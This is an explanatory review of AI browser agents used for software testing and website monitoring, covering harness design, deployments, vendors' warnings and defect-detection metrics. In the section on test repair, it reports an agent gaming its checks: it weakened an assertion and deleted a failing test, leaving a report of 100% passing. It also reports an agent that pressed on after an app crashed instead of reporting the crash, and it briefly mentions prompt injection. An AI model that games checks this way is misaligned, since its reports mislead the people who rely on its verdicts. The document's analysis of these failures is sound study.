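# Browser-operating AI agents in software testing and website monitoring: reliability, risks and human oversight

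## How an AI agent operates a browser, and what testing and monitoring ask of it

A browser agent is an AI model that reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and navigating. A computer-use agent does the same across a whole computer, including the browser. Organisations use both to test software before release and to monitor websites for faults or changes afterwards. In older methods, people click through an application following written instructions, or programmers write scripts that repeat the clicks. An agent follows the written instructions without a script. Its usefulness depends on whether people can trust its conclusions about the site, and on what its clicks can do to a site that real people use.

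### A test in nine steps

Testers write their instructions as test cases, which are sequences of actions on an application with the result expected at each step. In a paper from the French testing company Smartesting and the LaBRI laboratory in Bordeaux, *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?* (Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues, 2025), the running example is a test of a classified-ads site that resembles Craigslist. A user logs in, finds a camera, comments on it and deletes the comment.

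| Step | Action | Expected result | Effect on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the homepage | Search bar, category menu and "Login" option are visible | Reads only |
| 2 | Click "Login" | Login page appears with email and password fields | Reads only |
| 3 | Enter email and password, tick "Remember me", click "Log in" | Homepage reloads with "My account" and "Logout" | Opens a session; leaves the site's content alone |
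| 4 | Search for "camera" in the category "Photo + video" | Results page shows listings in that category | Reads only |
| 5 | Enter "Falls Church" as the city, click "Apply" | Results page shows listings from Falls Church | Reads only |
| 6 | Click the listing "Nikon N50 Camera" | Page shows item details, a price of $30.00 and the seller | Reads only |
| 7 | Write a comment titled "Nice camera", click "Send" | Green bar announces that the comment has approval | **Changes data** |
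| 8 | Scroll to check that the comment is there | "Nice camera by Blake Sullivan" is visible | Reads only |
| 9 | Delete the comment | Comment list is empty | **Changes data** |

The actions and expected results come from Chevrot and colleagues, who do not sort the steps by their effect as the last column does.

Each expected result breaks down into assertions, which are single checks that the application shows what it should. Step 1 contains three, for the search bar, the category menu and the "Login" option. A test oracle is the source a tester uses to decide what the application should show. Here it is the column of expected results, but elsewhere it may be a specification, last week's version of the page, or only a tester's sense that a price of minus thirty dollars cannot be right.

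A test run ends with a verdict that the test passed, failed or could not be completed. In manual testing as Chevrot and colleagues describe it, one failed step fails the whole test, and a step fails if the tester cannot carry out the action or confirm the result. In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) instead fail a test when an assertion is false, but call it inconclusive when the agent cannot perform an action. If the developers had removed the "Send" button by accident, the test would fail under Chevrot's rule and be inconclusive under Salva's. The inconclusive verdict keeps the agent's own errors from being counted as faults in the site, but it means a person must also investigate when a button really is missing.

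An agent can report a defect where the application is correct (a false alarm) or pass over a real one (a missed defect). Chevrot and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed defects, since a person can review a reported failure, while a wrong pass goes unnoticed. That preference is sensible before a release, when a tester reads the report the next morning. It suits continuous monitoring less well, because an hourly check that wrongly fails a healthy site one time in twenty raises more than one false alarm a day on average.

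### The observe-act loop

The agent works through a test case in a loop. Nguyen (2026), in *Computer Use Agents in practice*, an account of a testing tool built at the consultancy ML6, describes the version that uses screenshots:

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, captures the current screen and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns one action in a fixed format, for instance a click at the point 286 pixels across and 102 down.
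3. The harness executes that action in the browser.
4. The harness captures the screen again and sends the new image to the model.

The loop repeats until the model signals that the task is over. The harness usually sends the task and a record of the actions so far with each image, because the model otherwise has no way to determine which step it has reached. The model only names an action, and the harness, which controls the browser, may carry it out, refuse it or hold it until a person agrees.

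One step of a test case usually takes several turns of this loop. At step 7, the first screenshot shows the top of the camera listing, so the model issues a scroll command. Once the comment form is in view, the agent clicks the title field, types, clicks the comment field, types again and clicks "Send". Only the next screenshot can show the green bar. If the site fades the bar out after a few seconds and the harness captures the page too late, the screenshot lacks the evidence for the assertion and a correct site fails the test.

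The agent can notice only what the harness captures. A screenshot shows the page roughly as a visitor sees it, including its layout, colours, pictures and any elements that cover others. It does not show content further down the page, the address behind a link, or whether a button works or is only a picture of one. The model must also work out where to click, which is hard with small targets. Harnesses often help by drawing labelled marks on the clickable elements, though Chevrot and colleagues found that their marks sometimes failed to separate small elements. Their screenshots also omitted pop-up windows, because the harness built the images from the page's HTML, which does not include them. In two test cases, the agent therefore had to deal with a pop-up that did not appear in its screenshot.

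The alternative is the page structure, known as the Document Object Model or DOM. This is the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's HTML. It includes off-screen text, link addresses and field names, but little about how the page looks. A "Send" button underneath a cookie banner is still in the tree, so an agent that reads only the tree may report that the button works when no visitor could click it. Sources disagree about the cost. Nguyen recommends the DOM as the cheaper input, and the more reliable one on well-structured applications, while Chevrot and colleagues point out that a page's DOM often exceeds 10,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and needs filtering first. Both can be right, because pages and filters vary widely.

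Browsers also produce an accessibility tree, a shorter structure meant for screen readers, which lists elements by role, name and state, such as a button called "Send" or a ticked checkbox called "Remember me". Its wording is close to that of a test case, but it leaves out most of the visual design and depends on how well developers label elements. An unlabelled wastebasket icon at step 9, for example, may appear as a button with no name. Some agents combine inputs. *Automate UI Testing with Gemini CLI, BrowserMCP and Playwright*, a Google tutorial for developers, describes the browser agent in Google's programming tool Antigravity as using screenshots and the DOM together.

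### Scripted tests and why they break

In a scripted test, a programmer writes out every action and check in advance, using a programming framework that controls a browser, such as Selenium or Playwright. In Playwright, the first three steps of the classified-ads test take about ten commands: open this address, wait for the search bar, click the link that contains the text "Login", fill in the email field, and so on. The script runs without a model. It does the same thing every time, quickly and at almost no cost.

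The script's weak point is how it finds elements on a page. Each command identifies its target by a selector, an expression that picks out one element of the page structure. Salva and Taguelmimt give a Selenium script for a university website in which one selector is `/html/body/header/div[3]/div[2]/nav/ul[1]/li[5]/a`. It starts at the header and goes to the third block, the second block within that, the navigation bar, its first list, and finally the link in the fifth item. If the web team adds a menu entry near the front of the list, visitors can still find the link easily, but it is now in the sixth item, and the script clicks whatever is in the fifth. The test then fails or ends up on the wrong page, even though nothing is wrong with the site.

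Not all selectors are as brittle as that one. Chevrot's script looks for a link with the text "Login", which still works if the menu is rearranged and breaks only if someone renames the link, for example to "Sign in". Nguyen's Playwright example uses the hint text inside an input field and identifiers that developers add for testing. Such practices reduce the problem, but someone still has to maintain the selectors as the application changes, and that work is the main argument for using agents. Google's tutorial gives the example of a demonstration dashboard whose logout button is labelled "Exit Gateway". In the plain-language test, the agent has to log out, log in as "admin" and verify that the title is "System Overview". The test never mentions the logout button's label, so it would still work if the label changed.

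This flexibility is a drawback in testing. If a developer had mistakenly put "Exit Gateway" on a page where the specification called for "Log out", a script looking for "Log out" would have stopped there. An agent that works around the wrong label misses the defect, unless the test case contains an assertion about the label. Agents also make tests less repeatable. The tutorial lists non-determinism among the limitations of BrowserMCP, the tool that connects its agent to the browser, and Salva and Taguelmimt warn that the same plain-language test may give different results between runs.

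### Why a tester differs from an assistant

Most browser agents began as assistants. An assistant succeeds if the user gets the result, such as a booked flight or a submitted form, and the route matters little. According to Chevrot and colleagues, a test case differs because the agent must perform the steps in the given order and check assertions along the way, any of which can fail the test. A testing agent also should not work around a fault in the site, as a helpful assistant would, because doing so hides the fault it was meant to find.

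For example, Chevrot and colleagues changed the classified-ads test so that it should fail. In step 7, the user now writes the comment and clicks "Cancel", after which both fields should be empty. Step 8 now checks that no new comment is visible. The site has no "Cancel" button, so a correct agent stops at step 7 and reports a failure. An agent that works around the missing button could delete the text from both fields, check that they are empty, scroll down to confirm that there is no new comment, and wrongly pass the test even though every assertion is true.

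Chevrot and colleagues first turned SeeAct, an existing web agent, into a tester by changing its prompt. The original prompt told the model to imitate a human navigating the web, and they changed this to a manual tester who must reach a verdict. On every turn, the model also had to label each step of the test case as done, current or still to do, and list every assertion of the current step as verified or not verified. Their more elaborate agent, PinATA, reached the right verdict on roughly 60% of their test cases. It divides the work among three components. An orchestrator keeps track of the test case and gives an actor one action at a time. After each action, an assertor compares the screenshot with the expected result. If the action seems to have failed, the orchestrator requests another attempt, until the action succeeds or looks impossible. Another attempt is harmless on a step that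 only reads, but at step 7 it could post the comment twice if the first click on "Send" worked and the agent didn't detect it.

Salva and Taguelmimt instead add checks before and after each action. Before the agent acts, a readiness check tests whether the page contains the element that the action needs. Afterwards, an observation check tests whether the action succeeded and the page changed. For assertions, they first apply a strict rule, such as whether a given text occurs in the page, and use an agent's judgement if the rule fails. An assertion therefore holds if either check passes. This keeps a test from failing when its wording differs slightly from the page, but it also lets the agent accept an assertion that the strict rule correctly rejected.

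AI agents' general skill with computers has improved quickly. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from the research group XLANG Lab, consists of 108 desktop and web workflows that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Its full-completion score counts a task only when every checkpoint passes, while its partial score averages the share of checkpoints met, so the two are not comparable. In the original June paper, the best model completed 20.6% of tasks in full and had a partial score of 54.8%. In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.33% of tasks completed in full and a partial score of 77.67%.

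For testing, how models failed in the June paper matters more than the totals. The models of that time had little trouble clicking and typing, but they lost track of stated constraints, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped verification. Under 7% of their effort went to finding and fixing their own errors. Newer models may do better, but most of a tester's job is verification, which a rising completion score does not directly measure.

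### What a run leaves behind, and on whose site

The classified-ads test deletes its comment at step 9, but the agent may not get that far. It may run out of allowed actions, or the browser may crash. The agent may also correctly stop at step 8 because the comment hasn't appeared and the test has failed. If the site had stored the comment but was slow to display it, the comment would then stay on the listing.

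The leftover comment also spoils the next run. Step 7 posts a second comment. At step 8 the agent looks for "Nice camera by Blake Sullivan" and finds the old comment, so it misses the defect if the new one never appeared. At step 9 it deletes one comment and the list is still not empty, so it raises a false alarm about a site that deletes comments correctly. Chevrot and colleagues avoided these errors by resetting each application to its initial state before every test. This is a reasonable way to measure verdicts, but their results don't show how agents perform on a site that nobody can reset.

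Whether a reset is possible depends largely on where the agent works. Many organisations keep a staging environment, a copy of the application used for testing and separate from production, the system that real users reach. An organisation that tests its own application on staging is in the safest position. Its specification serves as an oracle, it can create accounts and listings and wipe them afterwards, and the seller of the Nikon N50 is not a real person. The main danger is a wrong verdict, which lets a defect through to release or makes developers look for one that does not exist. The protection lasts only as long as the copy is separate from production. For example, a staging site connected to the real mail server can still send real email.

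Synthetic monitoring means scheduled automated visits to a live site to check that it still works. It is meant to catch problems that staging cannot, such as an expired certificate or a failed database in production. Steps 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 of the example could run every hour without altering anyone's data. Salva and Taguelmimt give a similarly harmless example, in which the agent opens the university's site, clicks through to the news page, and checks that it has links containing the name of a particular research project. But a monitor that only reads pages cannot detect that comments have stopped working. To check that, the agent has to post a comment on a live listing, and the seller may receive a notification that step 9 cannot undo. The owner can set aside a test account and a dummy listing, but must then rely on the agent to click only on that listing. The expected result at step 9 is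 also unsafe on a live site, because "comment list is empty" is false for any listing where a real customer has commented.

Agents can also monitor sites that belong to someone else, for example to track a competitor's prices or a regulator's announcements. The agent has no specification for such a site and often cannot tell a fault from a deliberate change. It can only compare the page with the previous visit or check it against the question that prompted the monitoring. It also cannot reset the site or ask for a staging copy. XLANG Lab built its own versions of 31 web services for *OSWorld 2.0* partly because live third-party sites change their layout and block automated visitors. A monitoring agent has to cope with both, and it may mistake a blocked page for an outage. Strangers write the text on these pages and may plant instructions for the agent in it (prompt injection), which can also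 happen in the comment section of one's own site. Some third-party sites also require a login. Google's tutorial proposes an agent that logs in to a site, works through its menus and summarises what it finds. The task only requires reading, but a wrong click inside the account takes effect in the user's name.

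## What organisations report about using browser agents for testing and monitoring

Organisations use browser agents for testing and monitoring in seven main ways. The table shows how each divides the work between a person and the agent, and where the agent usually works.

| Use | What a person does | What the agent does | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running written test cases | Writes the test case, investigates failures | Carries out the steps and gives a verdict | Staging or a test device |
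| Exploring without a script | Supplies an address, confirms the findings | Chooses what to click and lists defects | Staging or a live site |
| Simulating users | Decides whether a finding would trouble real visitors | Acts as a visitor and lists usability problems | Staging or a live site |
| Writing and repairing scripts | Describes the test, reviews the script | Produces a script that then runs without a model | Staging |
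| Checking a coding agent's work | Requests a change, reviews the result | Edits the code, then tries it in a browser | The developer's own computer |
| Scheduled checks | Sets the task and the timetable, responds to problems | Visits the site and describes its state | Production |
| Watching third-party pages | Chooses the pages and the facts to follow | Collects the facts at each visit | Someone else's live site |

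Some of these uses have measured results, mostly from the tool's developers. For others, the only evidence is help pages, which show that a feature exists but not how well it works.

### Running written test cases

The vehicle manufacturer Volvo Group uses an agent in production to test the touchscreens in its vehicles. The agent operates Android screens rather than websites, but it works in the same loop of screenshot, element tree and action. Testers write the test cases in plain language, such as an instruction to open the climate control app, turn the floor air on and turn it off again. A team of developers maintains the harness.

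In *Build or Adopt?*, Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this system on 66 tasks derived from Volvo's own test cases. They ran each task twice on a test rig. An AI model judged from the recordings that the agent had completed the task in 55–61% of runs, depending on the agent's model and harness. The version Volvo uses in production took about five minutes and cost $0.13 in model fees per task.

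These percentages measure how often the agent completed its task, not how often it judged the software correctly. When a run fails, someone still has to find out whether the application or the agent caused the failure. Khoee and colleagues interviewed ten Volvo practitioners, including five testers. The testers described checking screenshots and logs to confirm failures, and sometimes repeating the whole workflow by hand. One estimated that about 60 tests take five hours. Testers still valued the agent because it can run overnight unattended.

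One tester also saw the agent's behaviour change when the AI team updated it. After one update, the agent began to misjudge whether media was playing and failed tasks it had previously passed. After a model update, it kept trying to complete a task when the application had crashed, instead of reporting the crash. An update to the agent can therefore change a test's verdict even if the application stays the same.

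Volvo is considering replacing its own harness with a general-purpose one, so Khoee and colleagues compared Volvo's harness with Claude Code and OpenCode, which were originally built for programming. Success rates on Volvo's step-by-step tests were similar. The general-purpose harnesses cost 2.6 to 10.7 times as much in model fees, but Khoee and colleagues estimate that the total monthly cost of a nightly test suite would be 3–66% lower, because maintenance would fall from half of a full-time job to a tenth of one. The estimate includes engineers' time and model fees, but not the hours testers spend checking failures.

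The general-purpose harnesses did better than Volvo's on open-ended tasks in the Google Maps app, mainly because they recovered from their mistakes. They succeeded in 78–83% of runs that included at least one wrong action, compared with 24–53% for Volvo's harness. In a test, this ability to recover can hide a defect, as with the missing "Cancel" button in the classified-ads example, so Khoee and colleagues advise teams to make the agent stop and report when the application fails.

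Their tasks in the Booking.com app show a similar conflict over side effects. In some runs the agent stopped at the final payment or personal-details screen, and they found it debatable whether it had succeeded. The judging model counted nearly all of these unclear runs as failures, although many testers would want the agent to stop at that point on a live site.

OpenAI published a browser version of this pattern in June 2025 as a demonstration for developers. The user writes a test case and gives a web application's address, and OpenAI's computer-use model carries out the steps through Playwright. The package includes a sample online shop to test. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases a demo of its AI agent for automated front-end testing* described it as an early concept study, so it is not evidence that organisations rely on such agents.

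### Exploring a site and acting as a visitor

A written test case finds only the defects that its author thought to check for. *AI Agents for Web Testing* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes WebProber, a tool that needs only a web address to start. It gives an agent a prompt listing features to try and common faults for that type of site. The researchers wrote this prompt over several rounds, adding newly confirmed bugs each time. Working from screenshots, the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it has tested the feature or used up its allowed steps. A model then reviews the full record of the visit and lists defects. Every stage used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025.

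The researchers ran WebProber on 120 personal websites of academics, collected from author profiles on the peer-review platform OpenReview. It found 29 problems that they confirmed by inspecting the results themselves. One site had a "Read more here" link that led to the wrong paper, and another listed a "fall break" in the syllabus for a spring course. A conventional script would be unlikely to catch either fault, because both pages load normally and the error is in the meaning.

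The other 85% of WebProber's reported defects were false alarms, so its precision, the share of reported defects that are real, was about 15%. Most false alarms came from the automated browser. For instance, its security settings blocked some PDF files, and the agent reported the files as broken. Others came from missing knowledge. The agent flagged a reference to a 2029 conference as a typing error, although large conferences appoint organisers years ahead. A newer model might avoid the second kind of mistake, but it still couldn't check a PDF that the browser blocks.

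Ye and colleagues searched 80 of the sites by hand to estimate what WebProber missed, and found 32 bugs. The agent had found 19 of them, a recall (the share of real bugs reported) of 59%. Most of the missed bugs were several pages deep, and the agent had ended its single visit before reaching them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overlooked some bugs, so the true recall could be lower. They also claim that conventional tools missed many of the 29 problems, but they don't describe running any such tool on the same sites.

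Ye and colleagues' results support using WebProber to find bugs better than using it to simulate real users, though they present it as doing both. A wrong link is a fault no matter who clicks on it, but a usability problem depends on how people react, and the researchers compared the agent's findings with their own inspection, not with visitors' behaviour. In the PDF false alarms, the agent got stuck where a person with an ordinary browser would not have. An agent's difficulty with a page is therefore a reason to test that page with people, but not yet evidence that people struggle there.

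### Writing and repairing scripts

An agent can also write a conventional script instead of clicking through the test itself each time. *Playwright Agents* (O'Brien, 2025) introduced three agents for this in October 2025, and Playwright has included them since version 1.56. According to Playwright, the planner explores the application and writes a test plan, the generator turns the plan into test files, and the healer runs the tests and repairs those that fail. This helps on live sites because a person can read the script and see every click before it runs.

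Júnior (2025), in *GenIA-E2ETest*, tested a similar generator on two web applications. The scripts reached 82% precision and 85% recall in execution, and people had to change about 10% of them by hand. These precision and recall figures measure how well the scripts ran, not how many defects they found.

Pasupuleti, Bayyavarapu and Tyagi (2026), who list IBM, Docusign and Salesforce as affiliations, report a larger evaluation in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance*. They built a system that turns plain-language descriptions into scripts and tried it on 176 scenarios in four production applications: an online shop, a business dashboard, a content management system and a banking portal. They claim, based entirely on their own measurements, that it reduced navigation failures eightfold and cut the time needed to create a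 test by 75%.

The baseline for the navigation claim is an earlier version of the same system. In that version, the model's scripts often clicked the wrong link when several links on a page led to the same place. The developers replaced such clicks with commands that open the target address directly, and navigation failures fell from 40% to 5%. It is unclear what these are percentages of, since the starting figures for the four types of failure add up to 115%.

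The fix also makes the test weaker. If a developer accidentally disables the "Contact" link in a menu, a script that clicks the link will fail, but one that opens the contact page by its address will pass, even though customers cannot get there from the menu.

The system's overall success rate rose from 55% to 93%, but Pasupuleti and colleagues counted a test as successful if at least 80% of its steps worked. By that rule, the nine-step classified-ads test would succeed even if the script never deleted its comment. When every step had to work, the rate was 71%. Both figures measure whether the scripts ran, and the researchers did not plant ordinary functional defects to see whether the tests would catch them.

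The time saving is measured against a different baseline, writing Selenium scripts by hand. The system took 6.1 minutes per test, compared with 23.5 minutes for manual work. The paper divides each time by its success rate, which gives 6.6 and 24.7 minutes. With the stricter 71% rate, the system's figure would be about 8.6 minutes, still roughly a third of the manual time. The paper doesn't state who wrote or timed the manual scripts, or whether the manual success rate of 95% required every step to work. The comparison is evidence that drafting is faster, but it doesn't establish how much time a team saves once it has corrected the scripts and investigated their failures.

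The system can also attempt attacks that a tester describes in plain language, such as logging in as one customer and opening another's invoice. It detected 78–95% of the 47 vulnerabilities that the authors already knew of from their own audit, depending on the type, with false-alarm rates of 3–12%. The browser runs in an isolated container, which protects the computer it runs on but not the website, so if the invoice test succeeded in production, the agent would see a real customer's invoice.

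Repairing a failing test carries a separate risk, because the test may be correct. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (Lee, 2026) analyses a prototype that chose features of a large business application to test, wrote Playwright scripts for them, and repaired the scripts when they failed. The analysis covers all 300 consecutive reports that the system produced over 126 days, including failures. In 113 of them, the system produced no runnable test. These 113 came in one unbroken sequence near the end, while the planning agent continued to produce sensible plans.

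Of the ten groups of scripts, one worked at the first attempt and six more passed after repairs. Lee's table gives an average of 3.4 rounds of repair for these seven groups, although the abstract gives 4.4. In one of the seven, the agent had weakened a check. The original required a value to equal 5, and the new one accepted almost any value that was not zero or empty, so a page that wrongly showed 4 would pass. In another, the agent deleted a test it could not repair, and the final report showed that 100% of the remaining tests had passed. If these two groups are counted as failures, the success rate falls from 70% to 50%.

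Lee classified the outcomes alone. The prototype used its own repair agent, so the figures do not measure Playwright's healer, but the same danger exists in any tool that edits tests until they pass. Lee recommends that a person approve every change to an assertion and every reduction in the number of tests. Software can detect both changes automatically, so the review takes little work.

### Coding agents that check their own work

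Programming agents can now often use a browser to test the code they have just written. In an example from Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, a developer who has changed a login form asks the agent to open the application on the developer's computer, submit invalid data, and check that the error messages appear correctly. The agent can also read the browser's console, which shows errors that visitors don't see. OpenAI's *In-app browser* describes the same use for Codex, the company's programming agent, which can open a local page, reproduce a layout fault, correct the code, and check the page again.

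Testing a local application is among the safer uses of a browser agent, provided that the application does not connect to live services. The agent's verdict is harder to trust, because if it misunderstood the request when it wrote the code, it may repeat the mistake when it checks the page. This is more likely in the login example, where the developer does not say what the correct error messages are. An expected result written by someone other than the agent would give it a proper standard to check against.

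In these pages, neither company reports how many faults the check catches. Builder Methods, a training site for developers, shows a small independent trial in *Claude Code for Chrome Browser Testing*, in which the agent creates a to-do list, adds an item and ticks it off. The trainer found the tool useful for quick, occasional checks but slow, and its screenshots did not always work. The lesson is undated, and the product may have improved since.

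### Scheduled checks and other people's sites

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, offers scheduled tasks that can be used for monitoring. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* lists daily, weekly, monthly and annual intervals. A daily task can check each morning whether a page has changed, but it can't detect an outage quickly. If an online shop fails at 9:05 and the daily check ran at 9:00, the next check is almost 24 hours away. Teams that need faster warning can have an agent write a script once, then run it every few minutes without a model.

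In *Claude for Chrome*, blogger Travis Media suggests a Monday-morning dashboard check as a typical scheduled task, and advises against using the extension for anything long and fragile or where a mistake costs real money. This is one user's advice and includes no count of successful and failed checks.

The extension can also collect information from other people's sites. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to save the name, price and availability of each item in a shop's product listings as a table. A company could repeat the task every week and compare the tables to follow a competitor's prices. Any misread price would look like a price change, so a person should check the page before acting on an important difference. An unattended check can also stall because Claude Code pauses when it reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors)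 and asks the user to deal with it.

### The makers' warnings

OpenAI's testing demonstration carries the strictest warning. OpenAI restricts it to test environments and discourages users from trusting the model on signed-in sites or with high-stakes tasks, because it may make mistakes or be misled by malicious content. But OpenAI also offers a product for signed-in sites. Its *Codex Chrome extension* gives examples such as updating a customer's account in Salesforce. By default, Codex asks for permission before using each new website, and OpenAI labels the setting that turns this off "Elevated Risk".

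OpenAI's pages differ on whether its built-in browser can reach private accounts. The developer page for Codex rules out signing in, while *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains how to sign in and tells users to stop the task if the wrong account or page opens. A team that relies on the browser having no access to accounts should therefore check whether its own version allows signing in.

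Claude Code shares the logins of the user's browser, so a developer who connects it to test a local page also gives it access to any site where the developer is signed in, although site permissions can limit this. Anthropic describes the Claude in Chrome extension as "still risky" despite its safety classifiers, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* names prompt injection as the biggest risk. For Cowork, which runs the extension's side panel, Anthropic advises users to choose sites deliberately, especially those that handle money or personal information.

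These warnings are worth taking seriously, since companies have little reason to exaggerate the dangers of their own products. However, they do not show how often harm occurs, and they concern what the agent might do to a site or an account far more than whether it judges the software correctly.

### What deployers' reports leave out

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 people who build AI agents, covering why they built them, how they designed and evaluated them, and what problems they had. The main results cover the 86 systems that were in production or pilot use, and the paper adds 20 case studies based on interviews. The researchers work at universities including Berkeley and Stanford, at IBM Research and at the bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

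In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% depend mainly on human evaluation. The classified-ads test would probably take more than ten steps, since the comment alone needs several clicks and keystrokes. Volvo's unattended overnight runs therefore look less closely supervised than most deployments. But the survey covers agents of every kind, in fields from banking to healthcare, so it does not measure how many software testers use a browser agent. Respondents also came largely from Berkeley events and professional networks, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented.

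Those results largely leave out unsuccessful projects because Pan and colleagues deliberately studied systems that had reached users. Companies' accounts of their own projects have the same gap, since a team that abandons an agent after a month has little reason to write about it. Lee's 113 reports without a runnable test are an exception. The prototype would have looked much more reliable if Lee had stopped collecting data before that last phase.

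Time savings are also easier to report than improvements in software quality. Among the deployed systems in the survey, 80% were meant to increase productivity and only 12% to reduce risk, and Pan and colleagues note that risk reduction takes longer to measure. A tester notices on the first day that a script took six minutes to write, but it may take months to find out whether fewer defects reach customers.

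Reviewing an agent's findings can take up much of the time it saves. WebProber's 29 confirmed problems were 15% of its findings, so it must have reported about 190 in total, including about 160 false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, that is more than 13 hours of work, or nearly seven minutes per website. Someone could look through a small personal site in that time. An agent may save more time on a large application, but a deployer has to measure the review time to know.

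Missed defects are the hardest to count, because a company learns of one only if a customer complains or another test finds it. Testers can measure them only in software whose defects are already known, either because the testers planted them or because someone has searched the software thoroughly. Ye and colleagues tried to do such a search by hand on 80 websites.

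## Benchmarks of how well agents find software defects

Researchers build benchmarks from applications with known faults and compare the agent's verdicts with those faults, so that they can count missed defects as well as false alarms.

### Precision, recall, specificity and F1

Each comparison has four possible outcomes, where "positive" means that the agent reported a defect. A true positive (TP) is a real defect that the agent reports, and a false negative (FN) is a real defect that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a false alarm, and a true negative (TN) is a case without a defect that the agent passes.

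| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | Share of real defects that the agent reports |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of reported defects that are real |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Share of correct cases that the agent passes |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall |

Recall and specificity don't mean much on their own, because an agent can get perfect recall by failing every test or perfect specificity by passing every test. F1 combines precision and recall, and stays close to the lower of the two. For example, WebProber had a precision of about 15% and a recall of 59% on academics' websites. Their average is 37%, but their F1 is 24%.

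Recall depends only on the defective cases and specificity only on the correct ones. Precision depends on both, so it changes with how common defects are, even if the agent's recall and specificity stay the same. Precision figures from benchmarks are therefore hard to apply to software where defects are more or less common.

### PinATA: right verdicts at the wrong step

The 2025 evaluation of PinATA, the agent that separates acting from checking, used models that are now old, but it is still useful because it measured false alarms on tests that should pass, which many later benchmarks do not. For three applications (the classified-ads site, a forum like Reddit and an online shop), four professional testers wrote 62 test cases that should pass. Two of the researchers rewrote some of these into 51 that should fail by asking for features that the applications lack, such as the missing "Cancel"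 button.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o, PinATA had a recall of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.57. It caught most of the tests that should fail, but it also failed 43% of those that should pass. Chevrot and colleagues found a similar pattern with two other models. Gemini 2.0 Pro had a recall of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.56. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest recall, 0.94, and the lowest specificity, 0.47, so it wrongly failed about half of the tests that should pass. The paper's abstract understates these false alarms by reporting a specificity of up to 94%. In the results table, 0.94 is Sonnet's recall.

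The agent's verdict matched the human one in 71% of tests with GPT-4o, but some of those matches were accidental. In the altered classified-ads test, the correct place to fail is step 7, where the "Cancel" button is missing. If the agent cannot operate the city filter at step 5 and fails the test there, the verdict is right, but the agent never reached the fault. If it gets past step 7 and fails the test at step 8, it has accepted something false along the way. Chevrot and colleagues therefore calculated a "true accuracy" that credits a failed test only if the agent stopped at the correct step:

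True accuracy = (tests failed at the correct step + tests correctly passed) / all tests

PinATA scored 0.61 overall on this measure, ranging from 0.48 on the classified-ads site to 0.71 on the forum. Its overall score was also 0.71 before failures with the wrong reason were excluded, so the drop is about 11 of the 113 tests. PinATA correctly failed only about 45 tests, so it had the wrong reason for around a quarter of them. The measure cannot detect the same problem in passing tests, because they all end at the last step. An agent that skips a check and passes a working site still gets full credit.

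PinATA gave the wrong result on 26 tests with all three models. Chevrot and colleagues examined each one and found five causes:

- **Missing browser functions (6 tests).** The harness had no way to open a second tab, the print options or the browser's settings.
- **Clumsy use of the page (6).** One form suggests places as the user types, letter by letter. The agent entered the whole name at once, so the suggestion "Rochester (Pennsylvania)" never appeared.
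- **Failure to see an element (5).** These include the pop-ups missing from the screenshots and the small elements that the marks failed to separate.
- **Misjudged assertions (4).** In one test, the agent accepted that a page showed its items in a grid when it did not.
- **Departures from the test case (5).** The agent took unnecessary actions or moved ahead of the script. In one test it checked a pop-up message a step early, which confused the orchestrator.

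In 17 of the 26 tests, the agent had trouble operating or seeing the page. Better harnesses can fix much of this without a better model. The other nine errors are specific to testing, and an assistant that completes tasks well could still make them.

### Why most alarms can be false

Nearly half of the tests in that benchmark should fail. In a mature application, most tests should pass, which makes a failure reported by the agent much less trustworthy. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tests, 50 of which should fail, and the agent performs as PinATA did with GPT-4o.

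| | Agent fails the test | Agent passes the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test should fail | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Test should pass | about 409 | about 541 | 950 |
| Total | about 453 | about 547 | 1,000 |

The agent catches 44 of the 50 defects (0.88 × 50) but also raises about 409 false alarms on the 950 healthy tests (0.43 × 950). Its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is therefore 44 / 453, or just under 10%. On the benchmark's own 113 tests, the same recall and specificity give a precision of about 63%. Precision is lower in the larger example because a much larger share of the tests are healthy.

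In this example, a pass is much more reliable than a reported failure. A pass lowers the chance that a test contains a defect from 5% to about 1%. A team that can tolerate six hidden defects among 547 passes could reasonably use such an agent to decide which tests people can skip. Letting the agent block a release would be unreasonable, since nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes.

Higher recall would barely reduce the share of alarms that are false. Even if the agent caught all 50 defects, its precision would rise only to about 11%. For at least half of its alarms to be real, it could wrongly fail no more than 44 of the 950 healthy tests, a specificity of at least 95%.

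Several researchers nevertheless prioritize recall. *GBQA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs in games, scores only recall, on the grounds that people can filter out false reports efficiently. Whether they can depends on the number of reports, and at PinATA's rates a reviewer would read about ten reports for each real defect.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) presents a system that builds web applications and uses a testing agent to decide what needs repair. The agent rejected all 20 broken versions of the applications, but also 5 of the 20 correct ones. The paper calls these false alarms "conservative but safe" because they only trigger an unnecessary repair. This holds only if the repair doesn't break working code. If 50 of the team's 1,000 tests involved real defects, the same error rates would produce 50 real alarms and about 238 false ones. Rejecting all 20 broken versions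 is also weak evidence that the agent catches every defect, since an agent that missed one in ten would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

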